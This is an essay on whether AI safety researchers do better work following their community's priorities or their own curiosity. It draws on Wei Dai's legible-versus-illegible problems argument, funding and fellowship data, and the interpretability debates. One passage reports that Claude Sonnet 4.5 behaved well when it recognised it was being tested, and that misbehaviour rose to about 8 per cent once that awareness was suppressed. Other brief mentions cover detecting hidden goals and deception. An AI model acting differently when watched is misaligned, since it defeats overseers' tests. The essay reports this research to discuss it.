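# Should AI safety researchers work on what their community approves of? Effects on the quality of research

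## What the dispute is about

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, fellowships, forums and organisations that work towards this aim. Many of its members came across an argument that advanced AI might end very badly, met people who believed it, and then looked for a problem whose solution would help, rather than starting with a scientific question they wanted to answer. People disagree about whether starting this way is good for their research. Supporters think a shared sense of what matters steers able people towards problems they would otherwise ignore. Critics think people who take their goals from an argument, and partly from a wish to please those who accept it, do worse work than people who follow their own interest.

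In late 2025 Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, illustrated the predicament in a short dialogue called "The Inhumanity of AI Safety". A tells B that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could bring material abundance with no further human effort. B is grateful and, after a long slog, becomes a published AI researcher. A then objects that capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer, does more harm than good on average. B switches to safety at great personal sacrifice, only to learn that the problem B has chosen is "too legible". B gives up that work as well and picks an illegible problem, but A reports that somebody has just made it legible, and B replies with three exclamation marks.

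Some readers disputed the joke's premises. One commenter thought that leaving a frontier company for independent research means a pay cut, which is an opportunity cost but hardly an enormous sacrifice. Another forum member took the dialogue more seriously, as a sign that the community may be recruiting people in the wrong way. On this reading, people like B act on "a kind of top-down partly-social motivation" to do whatever the AI safety community approves of, and this motivation is coercive towards their other desires. The forum member cites B's tone as evidence, because B never thanks A for a useful correction and instead gives in, swears a little and starts again. He or she considers such a system fragile, and would rather people cultivate curiosity and good character than approved goals.

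The reply does not say that A is wrong. All of A's corrections could be sound, and the complaint about B would stand.

### Legible and illegible problems

A's later corrections rely on an argument Wei Dai made in an earlier post. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see that it is unsolved, and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to deploy one, until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so there is a high risk that they will deploy the AI or allow its deployment anyway. He uses two categories for simplicity but says that legibility is a spectrum. Jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are plausibly a legible problem, since anyone can watch one work. Wei Dai's own examples of largely illegible problems include the philosophical competence of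 AI systems, meaning their ability to reason well about questions, such as ethical ones, for which people have no agreed way to judge the answers.

Wei Dai says that work on highly legible problems can have low or even negative value, much like capabilities research, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. An example with invented numbers illustrates his reasoning. Suppose leaders will deploy a powerful system as soon as every problem they can see has a solution. The legible problem, which they can see, will take five years to solve, and the illegible one will take eight, so they deploy three years too early. A researcher who helps solve the legible problem by year four widens the gap to four years, even if all the research is correct. A researcher who gets the leaders to understand the illegible problem, without solving any of it, delays deployment to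 year eight and closes the gap.

Suppose there is also a third hidden problem, which needs ten years. While the leaders were unaware of the eight-year problem, progress on it did no harm, because nobody was waiting for it to be solved. Once they are aware of it, faster progress brings deployment forward while the ten-year problem is still open. The same work now does harm because of something somebody else did. This is B's final misfortune, and Wei Dai seriously concludes from it that people and organisations should be ready to change direction when this happens, instead of carrying on with what they were already doing.

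This argument depends on leaders delaying deployment until the problems they can see are solved. A commenter under the post called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with xAI's chatbot, Grok. If leaders deploy regardless of visible problems, then solving one of those problems does not bring deployment forward, and B should have stayed put. Another objection accepts the assumption. Wei Dai attributes it to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people rate higher. Solving a less legible problem, such as aligning systems too capable for people to supervise directly, may first require solving a more legible one, such as aligning current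 models, so work on the legible problem builds knowledge needed for the other. Wei Dai responds by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

People who know the subject well have not settled whether A gave B good advice, and B never raises the question in the dialogue.

### Top-down, social, or both

The phrase "top-down partly-social motivation" conflates two things. A researcher with a top-down motive wants to work on a problem because a general argument or goal implies that it matters, while one with a bottom-up motive wants to work on it because the problem itself is interesting. A researcher with a social motive wants to do what earns a group's approval, company, jobs or funding. Both top-down and bottom-up motives occur with and without a social motive.

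A mathematician reads about AI risk on her own, finds the argument convincing and leaves number theory to work on it, which baffles her colleagues. Her motive is top-down, not social. An engineer joins his friends on a project in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. He would have been just as happy to join them on a compiler, so his motive is purely social. A fellow on a training programme has both motives, having picked a topic because the reading list presents it as a way to reduce catastrophic risk and because the mentors hire people who work on it. A student who is simply fascinated by how a small network learned to add has neither motive.

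The reply is aimed at people like the fellow. It describes their motive as "partly" social but leaves open how much, and the proportion matters. If they are motivated mainly by the argument, a better argument should change their minds, and this is not obviously a defect.

Coercion is a separate issue. Psychologists distinguish introjected motivation, which is acting to avoid guilt or win approval, from identified motivation, which is acting on a goal one has made one's own. The mathematician may have made preventing disaster her own goal and be at peace with it, or she may be working out of guilt, even with nobody watching. Her motive is top-down in both cases, but coercive only in the second.

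On another reading of the dialogue, the trouble is B's deference rather than B's motives. Each time, B adopts A's judgement of what is important without checking the reasons. Someone who cared only about the argument, and had no wish to please anybody, could jump from problem to problem in the same way by accepting each new argument on trust. B would then need to check the reasons but could keep the same motive.

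Real cases are less clear-cut than any of these. Wei Dai writes that considerations of this kind had probably guided his choice of problems intuitively before he could state them. He says the explicit argument came to him when he woke up, apparently because he had been trying to work out why he felt bad on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment.

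### Better in what sense

"Research quality" covers soundness (whether a result is right), originality (whether it is new), and relevance (whether it helps with the problem that matters). A result can easily have one of these without the others.

A fair amount of the argument about motives comes from different standards for good research. Suppose a fellowship persuades twenty people to give up puzzles they chose themselves and work on defences against jailbreaks. Their papers contain as many errors as before and resemble one another more, but they do more to reduce harm from AI. An observer who counts only soundness and originality will say the research has got worse, while one who also counts relevance may well say it has got better. The two agree on the facts, so no experiment could settle their disagreement. When someone claims that a motive "improves research", it helps to ask whether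 they mean its soundness, originality or relevance.

Everything A says to B is about relevance. Wei Dai's argument doesn't imply that papers on legible problems are mistaken or derivative; they can be correct, new and harmful. The complaint in the reply is about researchers' state of mind. To connect that to the quality of their papers, one would have to show, for example, that people who feel pushed into a topic have fewer ideas about it or miss more of their own errors. They might also drop the topic when they encounter the next argument, in which case the field would lose finished work but no single paper would be worse.

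### How approval reaches a researcher

The community whose approval is in question is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy, advocacy and similar work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are rough, because they are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, with an intuitive guess at the end. One commenter noticed that revisions had consistently raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the technical count might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. Even if the whole field were twice the estimated size, it would still be smaller than the staff of many universities.

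Many newcomers enter the field through a fellowship. People in the field describe a ladder of programmes from introductory courses to full-time research, though *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes a grid of readiness against type of work. MATS, which is near the top in both schemes, places fellows with research mentors. For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS (2026) advertised ten weeks with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, a stipend of $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing and meals.

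MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126, or 5.7 per cent, received offers. An automated screen and scoring rubrics cut the pool to 804. Those applicants then chose mentors to apply to, and the mentors' research streams ranked 189 of them. In the track for empirical work, research skill makes up half of an applicant's score, and MATS multiplies that half by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60 according to how closely the applicant's experience matches the streams. Someone with full marks for research in a distant field therefore loses 20 points out of 100. Mentors have good reasons to want fellows who know the topic, but the formula also gives applicants who see it a good reason to be working on the mentors' topics already.

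The companies also run fellowships. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's since early 2025. Its mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor, within the company's research priorities. Over 35 per cent of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) also published a list of priority areas for the fellowship it opened in September 2026, including safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows in such programmes can choose their problem, but only from options set by a prospective employer. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* lists favouring people who are concerned about AI risk, for jobs and for grants, among the ways in which the community gathers influence, while acknowledging that nobody gets anything done without some of this.

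Funding for AI safety research comes from few sources. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for small public grants, compares Coefficient Giving with other funders. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds.

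| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row. If we take them at face value and include the smaller funders that Manifund also lists, Coefficient Giving's share falls from roughly 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026. Funding would then be less concentrated than before, though the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

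A funder's decisions may rest with very few people. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs the active sign-off of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about forty people approve quick grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Several of the large funders mostly find their grantees themselves, and Macroscopic does not answer most of the proposals it receives, so it helps to be known to a grantmaker already. Approval can also depend on things other than research. Manifund notes that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew one recommended grant over the recipient's public statements.

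Forum standing also matters. Lightcone Commons, a new grant scheme, relies on fifteen part-time evaluators. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and Richard Ngo, all well known for their writing on LessWrong and related blogs. A researcher who posts there may be writing for the people who will later assess their grant application.

Community disapproval can also influence what researchers work on, sometimes deliberately. Under a follow-up post in which Wei Dai listed the problems he had tried to make legible, a commenter proposed that forum members openly disapprove of people who take jobs at AI companies, even jobs in alignment. The commenter thought social pressure might already do some good. Someone had registered disagreement by the time Wei Dai replied that the idea made sense, with exceptions for people who could explain why their work was not on legible problems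 or was still worth doing, and for those trying to make illegible problems clearer to their colleagues inside the companies.

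## The case for letting the community's priorities direct research

People who think the community's priorities should direct research have to explain why researchers would do better that way than by following their own interests. They make four main arguments, which do not all lead to the same advice.

### Curiosity has no aim

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, urged researchers to choose problems by working backwards from the goal of making advanced AI go well. In the comments, Richard Ngo objected that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity and a wish to uncover deep truths. Wei Dai agreed, and said such curiosity had generally driven his own work, but he asked whether it was also "what got humanity into its current mess". He thinks curiosity was the main driver of AI progress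 until perhaps the last few years, when money and power became more important.

Wei Dai would hesitate to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even people who already work on AI safety, because a problem can be just as interesting when solving it does harm. He thinks his own curiosity has matched what is good better than most people's, through luck or some skill he doesn't understand. But he suspects that some of his interests, such as his early interest in cryptocurrency, may have done net harm.

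Ngo argues that curiosity is not to blame. In the first few decades of the field, he says, AI researchers were trying to understand cognition. Those who took up deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, set that goal aside for results that were easier to measure, especially once progress came from making the networks bigger. To check this, he suggests looking for researchers who stayed away from deep learning because it didn't explain cognition. If he is right, there should be many. He suspects there were but hadn't looked it up, and he admits that it is easy to find ways in which such a theory fits the past.

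Even if Ngo is right about the history, that only partly answers the worry. A good theory of cognition would help people who want to build more capable systems as well as people who want to make them safe, and curiosity doesn't help a researcher predict which group will use it first. Ngo himself wants more science of cognition and intelligence to fix risks that earlier science caused, which is a fairly top-down goal.

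### Good intentions can do net harm

A researcher who sincerely wants to reduce risk can also make the world worse. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving a legible problem can do harm by bringing deployment forward. Whether the work helps or harms depends on how likely leaders are to delay deployment until problems are solved, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

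Suppose leaders will not wait. They deploy on a fixed date, and a researcher who solves the legible problem before then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Now suppose they will wait. Somebody would have solved the legible problem before deployment in any case, so the researcher's only effect is to bring deployment forward by a year. That leaves a year less for the illegible problems and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 point. If *h* is the probability that leaders wait, the expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, is

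2 × (1 − *h*) − 1 × *h* = 2 − 3*h*.

The work does good if *h* is below two-thirds and harm if it is above. At *h* = 0.5 the researcher lowers the risk by 0.5 points, and at *h* = 0.9 the same work, done equally well, raises it by 0.7 points. So two people who estimate *h* differently can disagree about whether anyone should do a project, even if they agree about its quality and about every safety problem.

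Several commenters thought that *h* was low. One expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic unsolved safety problems. Wei Dai replied to a similar objection by narrowing his claim from "legible" problems to problems that are likely to delay deployment, and said that his conclusion still followed. His examples were "wokeness" at xAI and, at most other companies, a model that openly wants human extinction or helps people build biological weapons on demand. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is an objection to much less work, because many AI safety researchers study problems that everyone in the field recognises and that have never delayed a release.

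Another commenter objected to the form of the argument, which is that people should not make a plainly good change because others will respond to it badly. The standard reply to such arguments is "good things are good". Wei Dai asked how the argument differs from the case against capabilities research. The commenter answered that capabilities researchers directly build a dangerous thing, whatever other people then decide. Wei Dai replied that a purely theoretical advance builds nothing, and that even a very capable system does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Capabilities researchers also want AI that is both safe and capable, so they could equally say that good things are good. Wei Dai's position seems stronger, at least against people who already oppose capabilities research because of how others will respond to it.

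The same commenter was close to Wei Dai's conclusion, but for a different reason that doesn't depend on leaders waiting for anything. The commenter thought that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the main example. That seems plausible, since a model that learns to please human raters may also learn to hide faults from them.

Researchers who want to help also have to think about what other people will do with their results. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Wei Dai and Ngo argued about whether anyone can do this well. Wei Dai thinks that consistently good strategy takes a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences, because the world is too complicated and changes too fast for ready-made rules. Ngo thinks it takes deep curiosity about what good strategy is. The strategic failures of the AI safety community, and of the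 related effective altruism movement, partly inspired his theoretical research on agency.

Ngo asked for an account of what has gone right in the world and how this sort of reasoning contributed. Wei Dai said good examples were hard to think of because people are "very bad" at such reasoning, but he offered a few, including the game theory of nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on property rights and regulation. He also cited the decision by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, to change strategy in response to arguments, though too slowly. Ngo found economics the most convincing example, but wasn't sure whether game theory had made nuclear war less likely or had given governments an excuse to stockpile weapons. He also argued that if people are very bad at this reasoning, they should prefer strategies that need little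 of it, other things being equal. He thinks scientific skill and good character might serve instead. Wei Dai doubts that character can replace enough of the reasoning when the environment changes fast and people must get things right on the first try.

If good strategic reasoning is as rare as both of them seem to think, most researchers shouldn't rely on their own. That is a reason to follow the few people who are good at it, but not a community whose members are as bad at it as everyone else. Wei Dai's argument supports thinking about strategy, but it supports adopting the community's priorities only if the community has thought about it well.

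His post had more than 200 points on LessWrong, and nobody had cited an earlier explicit statement of its logic, although people had discussed AI risk seriously for two or three decades. He took this as a sign of how terrible humans are at strategic thinking, relative to the challenge. The person who selected the post for the site's curated list called the argument simple and obvious, but had never heard it before.

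Others thought that people in the field already used this logic. One commenter traced it to the idea in effective altruism that work is worth little if somebody else would have done it anyway. The commenter also cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, and understood him to be looking for problems that AI companies do not yet work on but will recognise by the time they are about to deploy a transformative system. On this reading, most researchers already prefer problems that others overlook but disagree about which problems those are. Wei Dai thinks of philosophical questions that almost everyone overlooks, while an engineer may think of a technical flaw that safety researchers know well but company executives have never heard of. Wei Dai’s *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* lists researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers and the public as separate audiences,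 so a problem can be legible to one but not to another.

A researcher who accepts the community's claim that a problem is neglected without checking it could easily be mistaken. The community may mean that the public neglects the problem, while the people who decide on deployment are already waiting for a solution.

### Newcomers know less than the field

Someone three months into AI safety doesn't know which approaches others have tried and dropped, or which problems several groups are about to publish on. Her mentors know some of this. If she adopts their judgement, she uses years of experience she couldn't gather before choosing a first project. She can form her own views later, when she has experience to base them on.

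Google DeepMind's team makes a similar point in its advice to less experienced researchers. It warns that curiosity-led work can be harder than work towards a set target because it takes more "research taste", a sense of which leads are worth following. The team says researchers who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting should consider more focused work, which will build skills that make later exploration more productive. As a compromise, it often recommends that people at an early stage pick a tentative target, explore for a few days, and then decide whether to change it. It also suggests that anyone who has been exploring for a while talk to somebody outside the project to help them stay grounded.

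This is advice to defer more about method than about topics. The team tells readers that they know their own situation far better than the team does and can better judge where their advantage lies. It put its list of promising research areas in a separate post because people can accept the approach but disagree about where to apply it.

One commenter's complaint is a reason to be cautious about both kinds of deference. The commenter had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. The commenter thinks the approach dominated the field for so long partly because of a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, a pioneer of the subject, and that the disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable. A newcomer who deferred to the DeepMind team in early 2024 would have worked on sparse autoencoders, a technique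 for splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. The team has since made that work a lower priority.

Another forum member called the complaint valid and was surprised by how many people disagreed. One of those who disagreed replied that a few people and projects matter far more than the rest, so a community is right to notice them. But this person conceded that LessWrong's members sometimes overrate theory and curiosity-driven work compared with simple methods that work. The reply supports listening to some people more than others, but a newcomer still wouldn't know which ones. The sceptic was an expert too, and anyone who deferred to that expert would have avoided the subject.

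Experience may also be a poor guide to what nobody has tried. In the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a commenter suggested that so many clever people could have missed such a simple argument because there are far more possible next steps than researchers to try them, and researchers mostly pick a rough direction and see where it leads. Finding an easy idea can be harder than working out a difficult one, so easy ideas may well remain. If that is right, a newcomer should take experts seriously when they say that an approach failed, but less seriously when they say that an idea must be worthless because nobody has had it before.

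### Unrewarded work is hard to sustain

Most people find it very hard to keep doing work that earns them no credit from the people around them. They may fully believe the argument for it and still drift towards work that their colleagues admire. On this view, the community's approval keeps researchers working on a problem they already think is important, whether or not it helps them choose the right one.

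This mattered a great deal when few people outside the community took the subject seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes AI safety in the 2000s as the "hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists". Working on it in its first decade presumably did little to help a young academic get hired. By the time of that review, OpenAI, DeepMind and several leading universities had safety teams, and the field was comfortably funded. Some parts of the field may still struggle to be taken seriously. Wei Dai cites a philosopher who considered the philosophical problems in AI alignment important but saw "not much of an appetite among AI researchers" for work on them.

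Community approval usually favors some topics over others. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai notes that problems obscure to leaders and policymakers are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders. A researcher who needs encouragement to keep going will therefore find most of it in work on well-known problems, where, if Wei Dai is right, it does the least good. He also discusses how status games distort morally important decisions in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

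Interest can also sustain people. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a response to the DeepMind team, retells the story of Galileo in Venice. Galileo built a telescope within days of hearing about the Dutch invention and showed the senators ships fifty miles away, hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. The senators saw its military use and doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, though he had no practical reason to look there.

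Someone who thinks researchers need approval can accept all this. Few people are as driven as Galileo, and even he had a salary. A community can also encourage people who take up unpopular problems, or at least not punish them, and a small group of friends may be enough. But this is an argument for having a community, not for letting it choose one's problem. Researchers who need a community have to let it choose their problem only if it rewards nothing but its favourite topics.

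### Choosing problems backwards from a goal

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of a team carefully choosing its research from the top down. The DeepMind team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Disappointed with progress, it now tries to contribute directly to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

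Google DeepMind's team describes a focused project as starting with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help. From this the researchers derive a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would bring the larger one closer. They usually can't work on the North Star directly because it concerns future models, so they measure progress towards it with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something new only if those fail.

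Suppose the aim is to catch an AI that is secretly scheming against its developers. One North Star is identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, some researchers train a model to have a particular goal, and others who don't know the goal try to identify it. Another North Star is detecting deception, with the possible proxy task of catching today's models lying about having faked a test. The team has doubts about this second proxy because it isn't clear that the available examples are really deception.

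In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, describes choosing a problem as applying a series of filters. He starts with everything that might help AGI go well, then keeps what is on the critical path, then what interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to do, and finally what they can study empirically on current models. He wants research to be both true and useful, and treats these as separate requirements. An objective test helps ensure that results are true, because researchers fool themselves very easily. The test's link to the North Star is meant to ensure that the results are useful.

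The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the North Star. If not, they need another task. Even a good proxy task can mislead researchers who try too hard to score well on it. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss any model that lies strategically. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways that someone could score well on the proxy without making progress towards the goal.

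Its main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team there took the difference between the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and used it to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. In the DeepMind team's terms, the North Star was to stop models acting differently under test, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best proxies available. The team notes that the change might itself have pushed the model towards bad behaviour, instead of revealing what it would do unobserved, but thinks this is unlikely.

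But this project did not start from a theory of change. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that it began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. His group of five tends to pick an interesting question and play with it until they understand what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful before that. In another of his projects, the researchers spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found anything that could become a task. The project might have gone nowhere if they had insisted on one from the start. The DeepMind team attributes such successes to very good research taste and early access to new models, which it expects many of its readers to lack.

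The DeepMind team's approach leaves room for curiosity, within limits. Researchers on an exploratory project start in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, and follow their interest for a period fixed in advance. The team aims for two weeks in its own projects, but says that the ideal length varies. At the end, the researchers look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the period once at most. In one project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The researchers guessed that the base model could already do this but didn't do it at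 the right times. After forming this hypothesis, they devised a test in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model was used only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Ngo thinks that reasoning with theories of change and a preference for work that pays off within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory. If nobody can justify the most valuable research in advance, requiring a justification will exclude it.

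The team had anticipated an objection like this, and concedes that it "might be true". Its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs, though they agree that some researchers should do it. But they expect too many to choose it, since many researchers find it the most appealing. They therefore think the next researcher should probably move towards pragmatism. They also point out that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. That seems a fair answer to the example of Newton and Darwin, who are famous because their curiosity paid off. The claim that too many researchers will choose undirected work is weaker, because the team reports it as an impression and admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. If the impression is wrong, or if enough people take the advice, the next researcher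 should move towards undirected work instead.

Rohin Shah replied to Ngo in the comments that he thinks the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo was dismissing. Ngo clarified that he doesn't think everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. But he does think a contribution is reliably positive only if its author is attempting something principled, and that about the only parts of AI safety that qualify are mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and goals are. Shah replied that almost any action can backfire, including a donation to a malaria charity, and that incremental safety work still reduces risk substantially on the whole. They disagree about how to choose problems largely because they disagree about whether ordinary engineering makes AI safer.

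Bau's example of Galileo is a weaker counterexample than it first appeared. A reader objected that Galileo had worked for years on the great scientific questions of his time and turned his telescope to the sky because he hoped it would help answer them. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others, and edited his post to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. On this account, Galileo's approach was fairly close to what the DeepMind team recommends, since he had an important question and a new instrument, and chose a promising place to point it. But he had no theory of change, and it is hard to see what proxy task would have led him to the moons of Jupiter.

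A later critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is about what happens once the tests are in place. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and pragmatic researchers compare them with less demanding methods that ignore the model's internals. The work that survives is the work that beat those methods, which may not be the work that taught researchers the most. Google DeepMind's team would answer that a proxy task can itself measure understanding, for example when researchers search for a planted goal or predict how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. This works if researchers choose such tasks, but the method doesn't require them to.

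The requirement for a proxy task also conflicts with Wei Dai's advice. It is hard to see what the proxy task would be for the philosophical competence of AI systems, one of the problems he considers largely illegible. One commenter suggested allowing work without a proxy task if the researcher can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is worth doing anyway. Someone replied that this was reasonable but "a high bar". When the available proxies are extremely limited, the DeepMind team usually advises waiting until models improve. One example it gives is detecting deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words, which it considers extremely important but too uncertain to study productively now. Wei Dai fears that companies will deploy the improved models before anyone has gone back to the problem. He and the team both reason backwards from preventing a catastrophe,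 but they would direct the same newcomer to different problems.

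## The case for curiosity and character over approved goals

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now criticises much of the field, thinks many people's trouble begins when they reason backwards from a goal, whatever the goal is. In his reply to Wei Dai's dialogue, he complained that B's wish to do what the community approves of coerces B's other motives. If he is right, a better goal wouldn't help B much.

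### How a goal can crowd out interest

A student who loves watching animals and is good at spotting odd behaviour might read that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, find the argument convincing and start to learn machine learning. At first the goal of reducing this risk affects only her working hours. Then, whenever something makes her curious, she asks whether it will help, and since the answer is nearly always no, she drops it. After a year of this, fewer things make her curious. She has to push herself to keep working, and she feels guilty when she stops. Then somebody tells her that her project doesn't reduce the risk. To accept this, she would have to admit that she gave up things she enjoyed for nothing, and then force herself into another project. She resents the news and doesn't think about it carefully.

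In *Please don't throw your mind away*, alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) compares interrupting this sort of curiosity to knocking over a toddler's blocks whenever the pile is three high. One reader of the essay recognised the process from experience. The reader immediately asked whether each new idea was useful for the goal. Most failed this test, and the reader trimmed and simplified the rest until they seemed to help, but by then they felt like obligations.

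This reader thought the process needs only a goal that someone cares about deeply and a bit neurotically, even without pressure from other people. The mathematician who left number theory for AI risk could do it to herself. If the reader is right, freeing researchers from the need for their community's approval would solve only part of the problem.

The forum post *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* gives an example of a new argument failing to change anything. An AI safety researcher had become fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people this, they answered that he surely wasn't more than 99 per cent certain, so he should keep working because of the other 1 per cent. The post acknowledges that a 1 per cent chance of something so bad is still huge. But a person whose top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important should look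 into that, and their answer gave him a reason not to. The post argues that a shared sense of urgency makes such changes of mind harder.

B doesn't fit this step well, because B swears but changes direction every time A asks. Ngo says that, ideally, people in B's position would notice that something is broken and rethink how they choose their work, instead of only switching topics. This is reasonable, but the argument then covers both people who give in too quickly and people who won't listen, which makes it hard to test.

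A goal also may not drive out other interests. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay reported being curious about useful topics and not about useless ones, and preferred it that way. Such a person has no conflicting interests to suppress. In the psychologists' terms, the student's motivation has become introjected, while the commenter's sounds identified. The coercion argument applies to people whose goals and interests conflict, and nobody in these discussions estimated how many researchers have that conflict.

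### A puzzle treated only as a means

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, makes a milder case than Ngo's. It concludes a series on "embedded" agents, which, like real AI systems, are physically part of the world they reason about and act on, and may need to reason about themselves. Standard theories of rational choice instead treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, as a chess player is from the board. Garrabrant and Demski say they don't understand how an embedded agent evaluates its options, models the world and itself, or breaks problems into parts.

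MIRI presents these questions as puzzles instead of as steps in a plan to reduce AI risk. One reason is that people who see a research problem only as a means to safety expect it to connect directly to a particular kind of accident. They might suppose, for example, that MIRI expects engineers to write future AI systems in second-order logic, a formal language for mathematics. MIRI usually has a more general worry, that developers may build powerful systems while they are still confused about what an agent is. Building the systems won't necessarily clear up the confusion, since brute-force search can produce a mind without anyone understanding how it works, as happened when human brains evolved.

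Garrabrant and Demski also think the two attitudes lead to different habits. A researcher who wants an answer because it would be useful is tempted to rely on whatever shaky premises she already has, so that her early thinking feels solid and finished. A curious researcher looks for what she doesn't understand and rechecks her assumptions. This claim is mainly about soundness, and it is plausible because someone in a hurry to be useful has a reason to stop checking. But a curious person can also stop checking because she has become attached to an elegant theory, and Garrabrant and Demski give no cases that show which happens more often.

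Garrabrant and Demski acknowledge that curiosity isn't the ultimate reason for choosing these problems. Most people who work on them do so because of AI risk, and Garrabrant and Demski recommend the curious attitude only "at times", as a counterweight to the practical one. A researcher could follow this advice by using the goal to choose a puzzle and then forgetting the goal while she works on it. Google DeepMind's team gives her less freedom to do this, because it wants a proxy task linked to the goal, a kind of link that Garrabrant and Demski mostly decline to make.

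She may also forget the goal for good. In a forum discussion of the history of agent foundations, one early contributor described it as "an extremely fun field" of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are now developing. A well-known paper on how programs might cooperate by proving things about each other cites this person for its main result. The contributor left it to others to decide whether the field deserves money or prestige. Curiosity seems to have produced original work here, but the contributor doubts its relevance.

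### Thinking that needs no justification

Most of Benson-Tilsen's essay is a dialogue with a newcomer who wants to learn machine learning because people seem to think deep learning may soon lead to AGI. Benson-Tilsen asks whether anything has seemed fun lately, and the newcomer mentions a video of an octopus making a strange swirling movement. The newcomer thinks it might be a display to attract mates or scare off predators. They are very interested in animal behaviour, but have stopped thinking about it to learn machine learning.

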